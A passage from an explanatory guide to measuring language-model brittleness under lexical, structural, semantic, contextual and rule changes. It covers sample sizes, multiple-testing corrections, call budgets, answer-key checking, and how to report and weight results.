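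Let $p_1$ be the share that goes from right to wrong and $p_2$ the share that goes from wrong to right. For a paired test such as McNemar's, the number of items is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real drop. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real drop of this size four times out of five. With 4% and 2%, the calculation is

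$$7.85 \times \frac{0.06 - 0.0004}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}170.$$

The version of McNemar's test that subtracts 1 from the difference is more cautious and needs about 100 more.

A test needs more items when more answers change in both directions. If 12% of answers changed from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, the net drop would still be 2 points, but detecting it would take about 4,300 items. A test of only 200 items could still reliably detect a larger drop, of about 6 points, if 2% of answers changed from wrong to right.

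Testing for five kinds of brittleness creates five opportunities for a false alarm. If the tests were independent and the model had no real weakness, testing each kind at the 5% level would give a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to test each kind at the 1% level, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 2.58, and the number of items rises to about 1,740. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of the five p-values with 1%, the next with 1.25%, then 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

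A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the model is robust. With 1,740 items and the same rates of change, the 95% interval extends about 1.1 points on either side of the measured drop. The tester should report that interval so that readers can see how large a drop is still possible.

These numbers hold only if the items are independent. A tester could produce 1,740 cases by putting new names and incomes into 20 templates, 87 per template, but a model that misreads a template will tend to fail all its versions. Even if the correlation between items from the same template were only 0.05, the 1,740 items would provide about as much information as 330 independent ones. Adding templates is therefore much more useful than adding names or incomes.

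### Calls and checks

The table shows how many times the model must answer if the suite has 1,740 items:

| Version | Calls per item | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run three times for the noise floor | 3 | 5,220 |
| Lexical | 1 | 1,740 |
| Structural, the other two rotations | 2 | 3,480 |
| Semantic | 1 | 1,740 |
| Contextual | 1 | 1,740 |
| World-model, one change that alters the answer and one that doesn't | 2 | 3,480 |
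| All versions | 10 | 17,400 |

The deletion test would add 1,740 calls. Running every variant three times, like the originals, would raise the total from 17,400 to 41,760 but would show whether the variants are noisier than the originals.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing with short questions like these. Romanou and colleagues made more than 1,800 test runs, and those on open-weight models usually took 5 to 15 minutes each on a single graphics processor. Testing agents takes much more computing time because each task may take many steps. Xu and colleagues used only 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks because the others did not finish within their computing budget, and a test with so few tasks can detect only large weaknesses.

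Checking the variants may cost more than running them. If 2% of the variants have a wrong answer key, a model that makes no mistakes can score 2 points lower. The tester needs to show that the error rate in the answer keys is well below 2%. If a specialist checks 100 random variants of one kind and finds no faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If the specialist checks 300 and finds none, it could still be about 1%. Checking 300 of each of the five kinds takes 1,500 checks by hand. Programs can do part of the work, for example by calculating eligibility from the income, the age and the limit.

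### Reporting the results

An average over the five kinds can hide the weakness that matters most. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B have similar average drops over the four groups of changes, 5.1 and 5.7 points, but very different weaknesses:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

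Llama would be a poor choice for a service whose software puts quotation marks or line breaks around each message, but a reader couldn't tell this from the average. A report should therefore give the result for each kind of brittleness separately, with its noise floor and interval.

A test report should also give the worst-case figure, which is the share of items that the model gets right in every version. Suppose each of the five kinds of change breaks 3% of the items. If they all break the same items, 3% of the items are unreliable, but if they each break different items, 15% are. The five separate results are the same in both cases, so only the worst-case figure shows the difference. The tester needs to fix the number of variants in advance because the worst-case figure depends on it.

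For agents, the report should also include how many tokens successful attempts use. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average to complete an edited task than an original one. The median hardly changed, so most of the increase came from a few very long attempts.

To decide which weakness to fix first, the tester can weight each kind by how often the change occurs and how much harm an error does. Here are some made-up figures for a service that answers 10,000 questions a month:

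| Kind | Questions affected | Right answers that become wrong | Extra errors per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 4,000 | 1.5% | 60 |
| Structural | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Semantic | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Contextual | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |
| World-model | 400 | 25% | 100 |

Rule changes affect only 4% of the questions but cause almost a third of the extra errors. In the month after a new income limit is introduced, they might affect 4,000 questions and cause 1,000 errors.

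The errors also differ in how much harm they do. Someone wrongly told that they qualify wastes time on an application, but someone wrongly told that they don't may never apply, and so lose the whole grant. The tester should count these two errors separately and give the second more weight. The weights will be partly guesswork, so the report should also show the unweighted results so that other people can apply their own weights.

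### Combined changes

Real messages often contain several changes at once. Maria might misspell "household", mention her sister and ask about the new limit in one message. If one change breaks 5% of items and another independently breaks 8%, the two together should break about 12.6%. If they break more than that, each change makes the other worse.

In Brittlebench, pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU score by up to about 45 points, and one change rarely offset another. The order of the changes also mattered, possibly because the second program edits the output of the first. Extra spaces, for instance, could give a typo program more fragments to corrupt. These results come from one fairly small model on one benchmark, and leading models may be less affected. Xu and colleagues applied only one edit at a time and left combinations to future work.

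There are 26 ways to combine two or more of the five kinds. Testing each on 1,740 items would take 45,240 calls, even with one version of each combination. Giving each item a random selection of changes takes fewer calls, and a statistical model can then estimate the effect of each change and each pair. The tester can also copy the combinations that are most common in real messages.

The most useful combinations pair a harmless change with one that alters the answer. For example, the notice about the new limit could read "For aplications from 1 Janury, the incom limit is £1,600", while Maria's question stays the same and the right answer is no. A model might read misspelt questions well and apply clearly written rules correctly, yet miss the new limit when the notice contains typos. Testing typos and rule changes separately would not reveal that failure.
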